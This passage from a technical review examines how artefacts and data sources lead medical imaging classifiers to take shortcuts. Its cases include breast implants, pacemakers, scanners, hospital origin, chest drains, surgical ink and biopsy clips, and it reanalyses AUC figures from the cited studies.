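Clips, unlike circles, usually lie in tissue that once looked suspicious, so the same may not be true of them even in a well-balanced dataset. Their location may explain some of the false positives that Ambinder and colleagues found.

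### Implants

The classifier performed worst on images with implants, with an AUC of 0.72. The share of non-negative images can't explain this, because it was about the same as among images without artefacts. A separate threshold for images with implants wouldn't help much, since sensitivity and specificity would both be only about 66%.

One explanation is that the implant hides tissue. Goldring and colleagues add that breasts with implants tend to be compressed less. Radiologists also struggle with these images. *Image-Based Breast Implant Detection for Mammography Dataset Curation and Near-Real-Time Deployment* (Ishwar, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that implants can reduce the sensitivity of mammography by up to 30%.

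The other explanation is that training sets contain too few implants. Implants appear in 2.8% of EMBED images, and some developers discard such images. The Thai detector in *Deep Learning-Based Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (2025) had no images with implants or pacemakers in its development data, and the screening model in *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) had no exams with implants.

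Hidden tissue seems the stronger explanation for the EMBED classifier's results. Judging by the size of the test set, it trained on roughly 7,000 images with implants and only about 560 with support devices, yet it ranked the support-device images better. A pacemaker usually covers a corner of the image, while an implant can cover much of the breast.

The density classifier also did badly on images with implants, where its balanced accuracy was 0.67. It recognised only 39% of the fattiest breasts and put 54% of them in the next denser class. That fits either explanation, since a white implant hides fat and few training images combined an implant with a fatty breast. Retraining the classifier with more implant images would help to decide between them. If the AUC stayed near 0.72, the tissue would probably not be visible in the images.

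### Pacemakers and other support devices

The results for support devices are much less certain. The test set contained 207 images with these devices, of which 133 were normal, and several may have come from the same woman. Schueppert and colleagues call the AUC of 0.83 significantly lower than the 0.86 without artefacts, but they report no confidence intervals. An approximate 95% interval for the AUC of 0.83 is 0.77 to 0.89, which includes 0.86.

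The score shift is clearer. Specificity was 45.1%, and although there were only 133 normal images, the whole interval (about 37% to 54%) is far below 78.5%. As with triangles, a higher share of non-negative images explains most of the shift. Pacemakers don't cause breast findings, but women who have them tend to be older and may have more findings for that reason, which would make the device a proxy for age.

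A similar pattern appears in chest X-rays. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used a clustering algorithm to find groups of images on which a classifier for enlarged hearts behaved differently. Pacemakers were a defining feature of one group. In that group, the classifier's AUC was 0.87, similar to 0.86 overall, but its specificity was 0.76, compared with 0.94 overall, and its sensitivity was 0.77, compared with 0.47. The classifier ranked patients in this group about as well as it did overall, but gave them higher scores.

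The pacemaker may not have caused the higher scores. Only 200 of the 22,281 test images had pacemaker annotations, and the group also had an unusual share of images taken from back to front. The clustering also used the classifier's predictions, so it was bound to group some images together because they scored high.

### Finding the images with implants

Testing a detector on women with implants requires identifying them, and image files often have a tag for this purpose. Goldring and colleagues found that the tag was set in only 40.9% of the OPTIMAM images with an implant or medical device. This figure understates how well the tag works, because some of these images are of women with a pacemaker and no implant, for whom the tag should not be set.

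Ishwar and colleagues measured the problem more directly in EMBED. They made their own labels, rather than using those that Schueppert and colleagues had published, by combining the tag with a field that radiologists fill in and with the presence of special views in which the technologist pushes the implant out of the way. When they checked the images by eye, about 23% of their labels were wrong. Just 50 exams had all three signs of an implant, while 19,588 had only the tag.

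Recognising an implant is easy by comparison. Ishwar and colleagues shrank their mammograms to 224 by 224 pixels, trained four models on 5,000 of them and tested the models on 1,000 more. The best model had an AUC of 0.999, and a network with only 155,000 weights reached 0.993. Dense breasts caused most of the few errors. A cancer detector can therefore easily recognise an implant even at a resolution that reduces a 3 mm clip to two or three pixels.

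DeepHealth tested Saige-Dx on women with implants before its FDA clearance, so Ishwar and colleagues are too sweeping when they write that developers of cancer detectors do not report results for these women. But a developer who relied on tags to identify women with implants could put many women in the wrong group, and errors on implant images would then be hidden in the results for the much larger group without implants.

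## Burned-in labels, scanners and the hospital of origin

Implants and skin markers appear in a minority of mammograms, but every mammogram carries traces of the scanner and hospital that produced it. If most of the cancers in a training set come from one hospital, a network can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Tsue and colleagues examined this problem in 2023 with funding from the company Whiterabbit AI. Their methods would work for any attribute recorded for each exam, including clips.

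### Four attributes and four checks

The study combined exams from Washington University in St. Louis (2008 to 2017) with exams from OPTIMAM, a British database (2011 to 2015). The American training set had 120,112 exams, 2.9% of them with cancer, while the British one had 16,693, 34% of them with cancer. British exams therefore made up 12% of the training data but 62% of the cancers.

Tsue and colleagues trained a network on patches centred on the cancers and then on whole images of 1,664 by 1,280 pixels. They looked at four attributes: whether the image had a view marker, which dataset it came from, whether the exam was screening or diagnostic, and whether the scanner was a Hologic Selenia or the newer Selenia Dimensions. They had four ways of checking for a shortcut:

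1. Compare cancer prevalence between exams with different values of the attribute. A difference is dataset bias.
2. Compare the model's scores between those groups, separately for exams with and without cancer. A difference suggests model bias.
3. Calculate the AUC on two artificial test sets. The bias-aligned set takes its cancers from the group with high prevalence and its cancer-free exams from the group with low prevalence. The bias-conflicting set does the opposite. A model that gives British exams higher scores will do well on British cancers and American cancer-free exams, and badly on the reverse.
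4. Try to predict the attribute, first with a new network trained on the images and then with a simple classifier that receives the cancer model's internal features.

These checks are easy to run because they need no image editing, but each leaves room for other explanations. The model might score British cancers higher because they are larger or easier to see. Predicting the hospital from the model's features shows only that the features contain that information, not that the model uses it to detect cancer.

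### View markers without a breast

In the American training data, 2.6% of images without a view marker came from exams with cancer, compared with 1.2% of images with one. The model described earlier, which received only the markers, had an AUC of 0.691 on American exams (95% confidence interval 0.644 to 0.736). On British exams, where cancer prevalence differed little between images with and without markers, its AUC was 0.542.

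Tsue and colleagues attribute the American result to the missing markers, but that may be only part of the explanation. In the American test data, 43% of cancer images and 24% of cancer-free images had no marker. By the formula used earlier for clips, the absence of a marker would give an AUC of about 0.59 on its own. This figure is only roughly comparable with the American result, because the image counts include diagnostic exams and the main test set doesn't. The network may also have used the lettering, which can identify an unusual view.

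To remove the markers, Tsue and colleagues blanked out everything outside the breast before training their first full model, which they call the original model. They report no version trained with the markers left in, so the effect of blanking them out on accuracy is unknown. This method also can't help with clips, which lie inside the breast.

### Balancing the two hospitals

The original model could draw on large differences between the American and British images. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart had an AUC of 0.954, and a classifier given only the cancer model's features reached 0.872 at the same task. British exams also scored higher on average, whether or not cancer was present.

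To break the link between dataset and cancer, Tsue and colleagues sampled cancers equally from both datasets during training, and did the same with cancer-free exams. They then trained a third model with the same sampling but only on screening exams. The table gives each model's AUC on screening exams.

| Model | American exams | British exams | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.945 |
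| Equal sampling | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.920 |
| Equal sampling, screening exams only | 0.882 | 0.919 | 0.905 |

Across the three models, accuracy within each country rose as pooled accuracy fell, so a developer who picked the model with the highest pooled AUC would have chosen the worst one for both countries.

The American improvement is less certain than it appears in the table, because the test set had only 102 American cancers and the confidence intervals for the first and third models overlap (0.792 to 0.878 and 0.844 to 0.912). The evidence is stronger that equal sampling reduced the model's dependence on the dataset. The gap in AUC between the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting sets fell from 0.367 to 0.092, and the AUC for predicting the dataset from the model's features fell from 0.872 to 0.692.

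### Why the pooled AUC was higher than either part

The original model's pooled AUC of 0.945 is higher than both the American and the British figure. This is possible because pooling adds comparisons that neither country's own test contains.

AUC compares pairs of exams, one with cancer and one without. In the pooled test set, either exam can come from either country, so there are four pairings:

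pooled AUC = Σ (share of cancers from *i*) × (share of cancer-free exams from *j*) × AUC*ᵢⱼ*,

where *i* and *j* each stand for one of the two countries. The test set had 102 American and 590 British cancers, and 11,491 American and 1,290 British cancer-free exams. British cancers were therefore 85.3% of all cancers, and American exams were 89.9% of the cancer-free ones. Multiplying these shares gives 76.7%, so more than three quarters of the comparisons set a British cancer against an American exam without cancer.

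The two mixed pairings are the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting sets. Calling their AUCs *A* and *B*, the original model's figures give two equations:

0.945 = 0.767*A* + 0.133 × 0.838 + 0.086 × 0.892 + 0.015*B*

*A* − *B* = 0.367

The solution is *A* = 0.976 and *B* = 0.609. The table shows all four pairings, with the same calculation for the model trained with equal sampling. The values for the mixed pairings are derived.

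| Cancer exam | Cancer-free exam | Share of comparisons | AUC, original | AUC, equal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | American | 76.7% | 0.976 | 0.932 |
| American | American | 13.3% | 0.838 | 0.861 |
| British | British | 8.6% | 0.892 | 0.918 |
| American | British | 1.5% | 0.609 | 0.840 |

The original model was close to perfect when the difference between the countries helped it and not much better than chance when the difference worked against it. This failure is hard to see in the pooled figure because so few comparisons are of the second kind. For the same reason, the value of 0.976 for *A* hardly depends on the reported gap. Even if *B* were 0 or 1, *A* would be between 0.97 and 0.99.

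A simple model of the scores provides a check. Assume that scores follow bell curves of equal width and that the network adds a constant *s* to every British score. Then

*A* = Φ((*d*ᵤₖ + *s*) ÷ √2) and *B* = Φ((*d*ᵤₛ − *s*) ÷ √2),

where *d* = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) as before, which is 1.75 for the British exams and 1.39 for the American ones. The first equation gives *s* = 1.04 and the second gives 1.00. The two estimates could have disagreed, so their closeness suggests that a plain upward shift of about one standard deviation explains most of the gap. With equal sampling, the estimates are 0.14 and 0.13. Most of the remaining gap of 0.092 then comes from the model being better at ranking British exams, not from a shift.

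Without a shift, the original model's pooled AUC would have been about 0.88, between the two national figures. The mix of exams affects the pooled AUC as much as the shift does. If the test set had contained equal numbers of all four kinds of exam, each pairing would have counted for a quarter, and the same scores would have given a pooled AUC of 0.83, lower than in either country. Tsue and colleagues recommend reporting each source separately or balancing cancer prevalence between sources.

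The same arithmetic applies to clips. If many of the cancers in a test set came from exams taken after biopsy, and a model gave higher scores to exams with clips, the model's overall AUC could be higher than both its AUC among exams with clips and its AUC among exams without them.

### Diagnostic exams and scanner models

Exam type produced the same effect within the American data. With equal sampling, the AUC was 0.861 on screening exams and 0.862 on diagnostic exams, but 0.903 on the two combined. Tsue and colleagues responded by removing diagnostic exams from training, which removed 3,848 of their 9,122 training cancers (42%). The AUC on American screening exams still rose to 0.882, while the British AUC barely changed.

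The model's AUC on American diagnostic exams fell from 0.862 to 0.809, so the remedy suits only a model meant for screening. Removing diagnostic exams may also have removed many images taken after a biopsy, and so weakened the correlation between clips and cancer. Without a record of clips, there is no way to tell whether this contributed to the improvement.

The scanner problem remained unsolved. Cancer was more common in exams from the newer scanner in both countries, at 1.2% against 0.3% in the American test set and 64.4% against 29.8% in the British one. Even the third model tended to give these exams higher scores. The gap between the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting sets was 0.083 for American exams and 0.102 for British ones. Tsue and colleagues couldn't balance the data by scanner because the American data had too few cancers from the older scanner, with only 14 in the test set.

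Correcting for one attribute can also make another easier to predict from the model's features. The AUC for predicting the scanner from the cancer model's features rose from 0.669 to 0.723 after equal sampling. Removing the diagnostic exams then lowered it to 0.680 but raised the AUC for predicting the dataset from 0.692 to 0.726. A developer who balanced an archive for clips would need to check again whether the features predict the scanner and the hospital.

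### Adding outside cancers to a Newfoundland archive

Developers also add cancers from other collections. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on an archive of exams from Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. The archive has 149 confirmed cancers among about 6,000 exams (*Full Field Digital Mammography Dataset from a Population Screening Program*, 2024).

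The researchers took an image encoder already trained on mammograms, kept it fixed, and trained only a final linear layer. They trained this layer on Newfoundland exams alone, then added cases from CMMD (the Chinese database), CBIS-DDSM (the American film scans), or both. All the normal exams still came from Newfoundland, as did the test set, which stayed the same throughout.

| Training data | AUC | Sensitivity |
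|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 | 66% |
| With CMMD cases | 0.644 | 55% |
| With CBIS-DDSM cases | 0.640 | 55% |
| With both | 0.620 | 53% |

Every addition made the classifier worse. The size of the decline is uncertain because a fifth of 149 cancers is about 30 women. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues treated each image as independent, although an exam usually has four, and they acknowledge that this makes their P values too low.

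They then used the same fixed encoder to predict which of the three collections an image came from, with an average AUC of 0.9998. Their preprocessing had cropped each image to the breast, blanked the background and scaled the brightness to the same range, so the network can't have been using burned-in labels. The images still differed in features such as film grain, contrast and noise, and the collections differed in population and types of case.

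Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues suggest that the cancer classifier performed worse because it learned to detect an image's source. It could have learned this because every outside image had a positive label. But the layer that identified the source was trained to do so, and the cancer classifier, which received the same features, could have weighted them differently or not used them at all.

Their tests of the classifiers on sets that combined Newfoundland exams with cancers from elsewhere count against the explanation. A classifier that had learned to treat Chinese images as positive should have ranked almost every Chinese cancer above the Newfoundland normals. If even half the cancers in that test were Chinese, the AUC would have been about 0.82. The actual AUC was 0.653, and the other two mixed tests gave 0.651 and 0.648.

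The decline may have a simpler cause. Each training batch of 80 images had 20 places for positive cases. At first, images from about 100 Newfoundland women with cancer filled all 20. Once hundreds of outside cases were added, the Newfoundland cancers would have taken up far fewer places, and the classifier would have learned mainly from cancers that looked different from those in the test. Comparing normal exams from several sources could show whether the source itself affected the scores, but neither outside collection includes normal exams.

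Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues scaled each image by its own darkest and brightest pixels, and they describe this step before describing label removal. If a label or a metal clip is the brightest thing in an image, it sets the top of the scale and makes the tissue slightly darker. Erasing the object afterwards would leave the tissue darker. Whether this darkening happens in practice depends on how close the brightest tissue already is to the maximum.

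More careful data preparation can improve accuracy. *LUMINA* (2026), which introduces a dataset from several manufacturers, reports better results across several tasks and networks after matching the brightness distribution of the breast area between scanners. *MammoClean* (2025) standardises three public datasets and reports that models trained on corrupted data did much worse than models trained on curated versions. But higher accuracy doesn't prove that a network can no longer recognise an image's source, and matching brightness doesn't change a clip's shape.

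### Scanners in routine screening

Commercial-scale systems also give different scores on different machines. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's detector on 115,973 exams from five British screening services. It flagged 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on the older Selenia. Tsue and colleagues found a shift in the same direction, but recall rates alone can't show whether Google's detector had associated the newer scanner with cancer or was reacting to a difference in contrast.

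Kelly and colleagues then ran the detector in the background at 12 sites in 2023 and 2024, using thresholds based on exams from about 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, and the detector's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Its AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the old and the new exams, so it still ranked them about as well, although its scores had shifted. New scanners and changes in the mix of cases were likely causes of the shift.

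*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested ProFound AI, a detector from iCAD, on 22,673 Swiss screening exams. At the same threshold, the detector flagged 23.5% of exams from a Siemens scanner, 22.7% from a GE scanner and only 5.0% from a Philips scanner. The Siemens and Philips groups had almost the same cancer rate, about 6 per 1,000, so prevalence doesn't explain the difference between them. The detector found 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens images and 65.7% on Philips images.

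An iCAD executive told Blum and colleagues that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The low Philips scores therefore probably reflect unfamiliar images, not a learned association between Philips scanners and healthy women. Lowering the threshold for Philips from 23 to 16 raised the number of cancers detected from 23 to 27 out of 35, a sensitivity of 77.1%. This modest gain may be overstated because the researchers chose the threshold using the same exams on which they measured the gain.

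Scanner effects aren't always large. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* found no significant differences between scanners in EMBED, except for lower sensitivity on the GE Senographe Pristina, which contributed few exams. ProFound AI found 19 of 21 cancers on the Swiss GE scanner, which was also a Pristina. Poor performance on one scanner seems to depend on the model and its training data as much as on the scanner.

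### Software updates

Software and settings can change how a scanner's images look, even when the hardware stays the same. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected the settings of 498 British mammography systems. These systems covered seven models, each with two to seven versions of the workstation software. Siemens systems ran at 80% to 150% of the standard radiation dose. All five screening units with Fujifilm systems had their own processing settings, and one centre had Siemens settings named after it. A network could conceivably learn to recognise such a centre from the processing alone.

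Mackenzie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a detector recalled about four times as many women after an upgrade changed the sharpness of the images, although the change was hardly visible. Adjusting the threshold brought the recall rate back to normal.

An earlier version of the audit, *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems* (2025), lists changes to metal artefact reduction and implant display among past updates. A clip could therefore look different after an update, and a network that had learned to ignore clips, or to rely on them, might give different results. Nobody seems to have tested this with clips.

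Software versions also change over time, as Goldring and colleagues point out. Over the same years, clips have become more common and larger. If an archive's cancers come from later years than its cancer-free exams, then clips, software versions and cancer labels could all be correlated, and removing the clips would still leave the software version as a clue.

AI detectors also change between versions. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian exams, all from one model of scanner. Version 2.1 was better at finding cancer overall. It gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, while the share of all exams with that score rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. But it also gave that score to more of the radiologists' false alarms, 31.4%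 of the 3,071 exams that had led to a recall without cancer, up from 25.2%. The results don't show whether women with clips had more or fewer false alarms after the update.

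## The same problem in chest X-rays and skin images

Researchers working on chest X-rays and skin images have added or removed an object in an image and compared the model's scores, which none of the mammography studies described so far did. Their best-known results date from 2018 to 2021. Other studies in these fields only compared patients with and without the object, or showed that a network could detect it, which is weaker evidence that a model relies on it.

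### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. According to labels taken from radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% in an Indiana network.

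A network trained to recognise pneumonia on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 in Indiana. Much of this drop comes from pooling the two hospitals' test images, which overstated how well the network recognised pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, while a rule that ranked patients only by hospital reached 0.861 on the pooled images. In Indiana, the combined network did no worse than networks trained on a single hospital, which reached 0.756 and 0.725. Pooling also inflated the combined British and American results of Tsue and colleagues.

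Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, to test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the rate at each hospital varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
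| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on pooled images and the worse it tended to do on images from Indiana. Because the researchers set the correlation themselves, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of existing hospitals. But the Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia. The confidence interval for the lowest AUC (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps with the one for the balanced set (0.645 to 0.819).

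A separate network trained to recognise hospitals correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Its heat maps, which highlight the areas that contribute most to a score, picked out the metal tokens that technologists place in a corner of the image to show left or right. The maps don't show that the pneumonia network also used the tokens. Covering the tokens wouldn't have hidden the source, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

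Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network could tell without error whether a Mount Sinai X-ray came from the emergency department or an inpatient ward. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the scanner was a useful clue to the diagnosis.

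### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A lung collapses when air gets between it and the chest wall, a condition called pneumothorax. The chest drain that doctors insert to let the air out is easy to see on an X-ray, while the edge of the collapsed lung can be faint.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined the errors of a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist on the team noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the network missed had no chest drain, and then labelled the drains in the test set. The AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients without a drain are the ones a detector should help most, because nobody has treated them yet.

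The paper's figure of 80% for the share of collapsed lungs in the test set that had a drain doesn't fit its other figures. If the researchers compared both groups with the same healthy images, the overall AUC should be the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs, which is 0.91. The overall AUC of 0.87 implies that about 59% had a drain. The difference between the groups is large whichever share is right.

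A group comparison doesn't show whether untreated collapses are simply harder to see, for example because doctors may leave small ones to heal by themselves. In *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent* (2020), Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues in Munich addressed this by recording the size of each collapse. They tested two algorithms on 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. One was CheXNet, a well-known network trained on the NIH images. Neither algorithm could distinguish collapsed lungs without a drain from cases with a drain but no collapse. When the team compared large collapses that had a drain with controls that had no drain, CheXNet's AUC rose to 0.875.

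*Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up study on part of the same collection, reports the size of the collapses in each group. Among patients with one collapsed lung, the gap between lung and chest wall was under 1 cm in 40% of those with a drain and 41% of those without, so size can't explain the difference in these patients. The healthy group may include some mislabelled patients, since a drained patient could still have a small collapse that doesn't show on the X-ray.

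A drain was present in 74.9% of the patients with one collapsed lung and in 12.7% of the controls. A rule based only on the presence of a drain would have an AUC of 0.81 on these images, using the formula given earlier for clips. CheXNet reached 0.778. A network trained on similar data could therefore owe most of its apparent performance to detecting drains, although the comparison doesn't prove that CheXNet did.

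The Munich team, which included employees of the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers, then tested networks trained with outlines of the collapsed area. One had outlines for 47% of its positive training images, and its AUC was still higher on images with a drain (0.767) than on those without (0.601). Another had outlines for all of its positive training images and reached 0.892 and 0.831, a gap of 0.061 rather than 0.166. The outlines probably helped, but the second network had also trained on images from additional clinics, including the one that supplied the test images.

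These studies are less independent than they look, because CheXNet and the network that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited had the same design and training images. None of the studies removed a drain from an image and scored the edited image. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that a network detected collapsed lungs less accurately in one sex than the other (P < 0.001), and that the difference was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data by drain. A shortcut based on a medical device can therefore look like a bias against a group of patients who receive the device more or less often.

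### COVID-19 and side markers

Early in the pandemic, developers had few X-rays of patients with COVID-19, so they combined them with older images of other patients. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) showed the effect of this practice. In one of the paper's datasets, the COVID-19 images came from a repository of pictures copied from publications and websites, while the 112,120 images of patients without the disease came from the NIH. Every difference between the two sources was therefore also a difference between patients with and without COVID-19. As one of the researchers told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021), a network trained on such data can learn to recognise the datasets without learning anything about the disease.

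The networks had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but 0.70 to 0.76 on images from elsewhere. A second dataset, with both classes from the same region of Spain, gave no better results. To check other explanations, the researchers tested simpler networks, as well as networks trained and tested with positive labels only where a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray. Both showed the same drop.

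DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and compared the effect with swapping random patches of the same size. In the positive image, the new marker reduced the log-odds of COVID-19 from 10.00 to 4.37, far more than random patches did. That divides the odds by about 280, yet the network still gave the image a 98.7% chance of COVID-19. This is direct evidence that the marker affected the score, but the published example is a single pair, and other features clearly contributed. In another test, moving the shoulders to the top corners of an image raised the score.

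The researchers warn that testing at a new hospital can miss some shortcuts. If the disease is more common in men everywhere, a network that recognises men will do fairly well everywhere. Zech and colleagues had made the same point about drains, since doctors in most hospitals treat collapsed lungs with them.

### Ink around moles

The best-controlled experiment on an artefact comes from dermatology. Surgeons often mark the skin with violet ink before removing a suspicious mole, and *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether the ink affects a network approved in Europe as a medical device. The researchers photographed 130 moles and melanomas before and after marking the skin, and also cropped the ink out of the marked photographs.

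| Image | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Benign moles flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Each lesion served as its own control, so differences between patients can't explain the 41 additional false alarms. The ink was real, so traces of digital editing can't explain them either. AUC fell much less than specificity because the ink raised the scores of most lesions but barely changed their ranking. Triangular skin markers showed a similar pattern in the EMBED mammograms.

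The cropped images caused fewer false alarms than the photographs taken before anyone applied ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It may also have helped by making the mole fill more of the frame.

The experiment proves that ink raises the score, but not that the network learned this from a correlation in its training data. The researchers suggest that melanomas in the training images may have had ink more often than benign moles did. Without a count of how many images of each kind had ink, ink could also raise the score because it resembles some feature of melanoma.

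### Large pretrained models

Developers train many newer models on large collections of images and text, then adapt them to a particular task. This broader training might make a model less dependent on any one clue, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect that it will.

*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained to match medical images with text. Without further training, each model compared an X-ray with one phrase naming a disease and another meaning "no findings". Five of the six detected collapsed lungs better in images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted measure of precision and recall. The abstract reports this pattern for all six, but the results section lists CXR-CLIP as an exception. CXR-CLIP was no better than chance at detecting collapsed lungs in another dataset (AUC 0.45),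 so its result is weak evidence about shortcuts. Training on radiologists' reports, which often mention drains, may strengthen the association between drains and collapsed lungs.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined the internal layers of MedCLIP, one of these models. They kept its image encoder fixed and attached 17 simple classifiers, called probes, one after each of its 16 building blocks and one at the end. They trained each probe to detect disease from the information available at that depth, then measured its confidence, defined as how far its prediction was from 0.5. In previous experiments with artificial marks, a shortcut confined to one spot had raised confidence in the later layers, while noise spread over the whole image had raised it in earlier ones.

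For collapsed lungs in the NIH images, confidence stayed low until the 13th block and then rose. It reached 0.35 to 0.41 in images with a collapsed lung and stayed below 0.25 in the others, although it was higher in healthy images with a drain than without one. Pedersen and colleagues consider this consistent with a localised shortcut. But confidence also rose late for collapsed lungs without a drain, so these layers may be where the encoder represents the disease. Confidence also doesn't show which diagnosis the probe favoured, so a drain could have raised its confidence that a healthy patient was healthy.

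The final probe had an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a far smaller difference than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found. This doesn't show that MedCLIP relies less on drains, because the researchers split both the healthy and the diseased images by drain. Each AUC therefore probably compares images that all have a drain or all lack one, and within such a group the drain can't help the model rank the images. The Munich comparison, which sets collapsed lungs without drains against controls with drains, would be a much better test.

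Poor labels make the result even less certain. Human annotators had marked drains only in images with a collapsed lung, so Pedersen and colleagues used another network's labels for the rest. According to these labels, 46% of the healthy test images showed a drain, compared with 12.7% of the Munich controls. Of five standout images the researchers checked, three had a drain that the labels had missed.

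Other recent studies also depend on automatic labels. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) reports 97.1% accuracy for its drain detector, which shows that drains are easy to find but doesn't show that a diagnostic model uses them. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used a weaker detector, with an AUC of 0.84 on 60 images, and discarded all images with uncertain results. The researchers then built training sets in which 75% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, almost exactly the share in Munich, and tested on equal numbers of images from each of the four combinations of drain and disease.

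Models that answer written questions about images seem to use similar clues. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested such a model on separating normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the model's most important concepts was "wiring", which responded most strongly to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. *RoentMod* (2025) comes closer to a causal test because it edits real X-rays, and its results suggest that current models may use shortcuts. But it focuses on models that treat one disease as a sign of another, so it adds little on devices.

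### Chest drains and biopsy clips compared

Doctors place drains and clips after suspecting or finding disease, and both are easier to see than many of the diseases they accompany. The table uses the Munich figures for patients with one collapsed lung and the Johns Hopkins screening figures for women without earlier breast surgery.

| | Chest drain | Biopsy clip |
|---|---|---|
| When a doctor places it | Usually after diagnosing the collapse | Before the pathologist's result |
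| How long it stays | Usually days | Until cancer surgery, or for life if benign |
| Present in images with the disease | 74.9% | 10.9% |
| Present in images without it | 12.7% | 11.5% |
| AUC of the object alone | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Most likely error | Missing an untreated collapse | False alarm over an old clip |

The comparison supports the limited claim that a network trained on hospital labels can come to depend heavily on a trace of medical care, and that good overall accuracy can hide this. It doesn't show how strongly any mammography model depends on clips.

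The main difference is that doctors remove a drain once the lung has recovered, so a visible drain usually goes with current or very recent disease. Surgery, by contrast, weakens the association between clips and cancer, because the clips that remain are mostly from benign biopsies. The table also compares figures from seriously ill hospital patients with figures from routine screening. A mammography archive with many exams taken between biopsy and surgery would be more like the chest X-ray data.

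Surgical ink resembles the clip more closely in that doctors apply both before they know the diagnosis. The ink experiment also produced the error most likely with clips, a higher score for a harmless lesion. But ink washes off, so patients rarely still have it at a routine check years later, while women still have their clips.

The drain studies suggest that clips could also cause a network to miss cancers. If a network learned to recognise treated cancers by their clips, it might learn less about the tissue and then miss cancers without a clip. In the Johns Hopkins figures above, about nine in ten cancers had no clip. A study that looked only for false alarms among women with clips wouldn't detect these missed cancers.

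Two remedies for shortcuts in chest X-rays and skin images don't work well for a biopsy clip inside a lesion. A chest drain passes through the chest wall and extends beyond the collapsed area, so a network trained with outlines of that area can learn that much of the tube is irrelevant. In skin images, developers can often crop out ink beside a mole.

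## Testing for reliance on clips and reducing it

To test whether a model relies on a clip, a developer can edit the clip out of the image and leave the rest of the breast unchanged. This works even when the clip lies inside a lesion and can't be cropped out. If the model's score then changes, and the editing itself had no effect, the clip was responsible. Easier tests, such as comparing groups of women or drawing heat maps, can't separate the effect of the clip from that of the tissue around it. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a 2024 review of methods for finding and removing shortcuts, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues conclude that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

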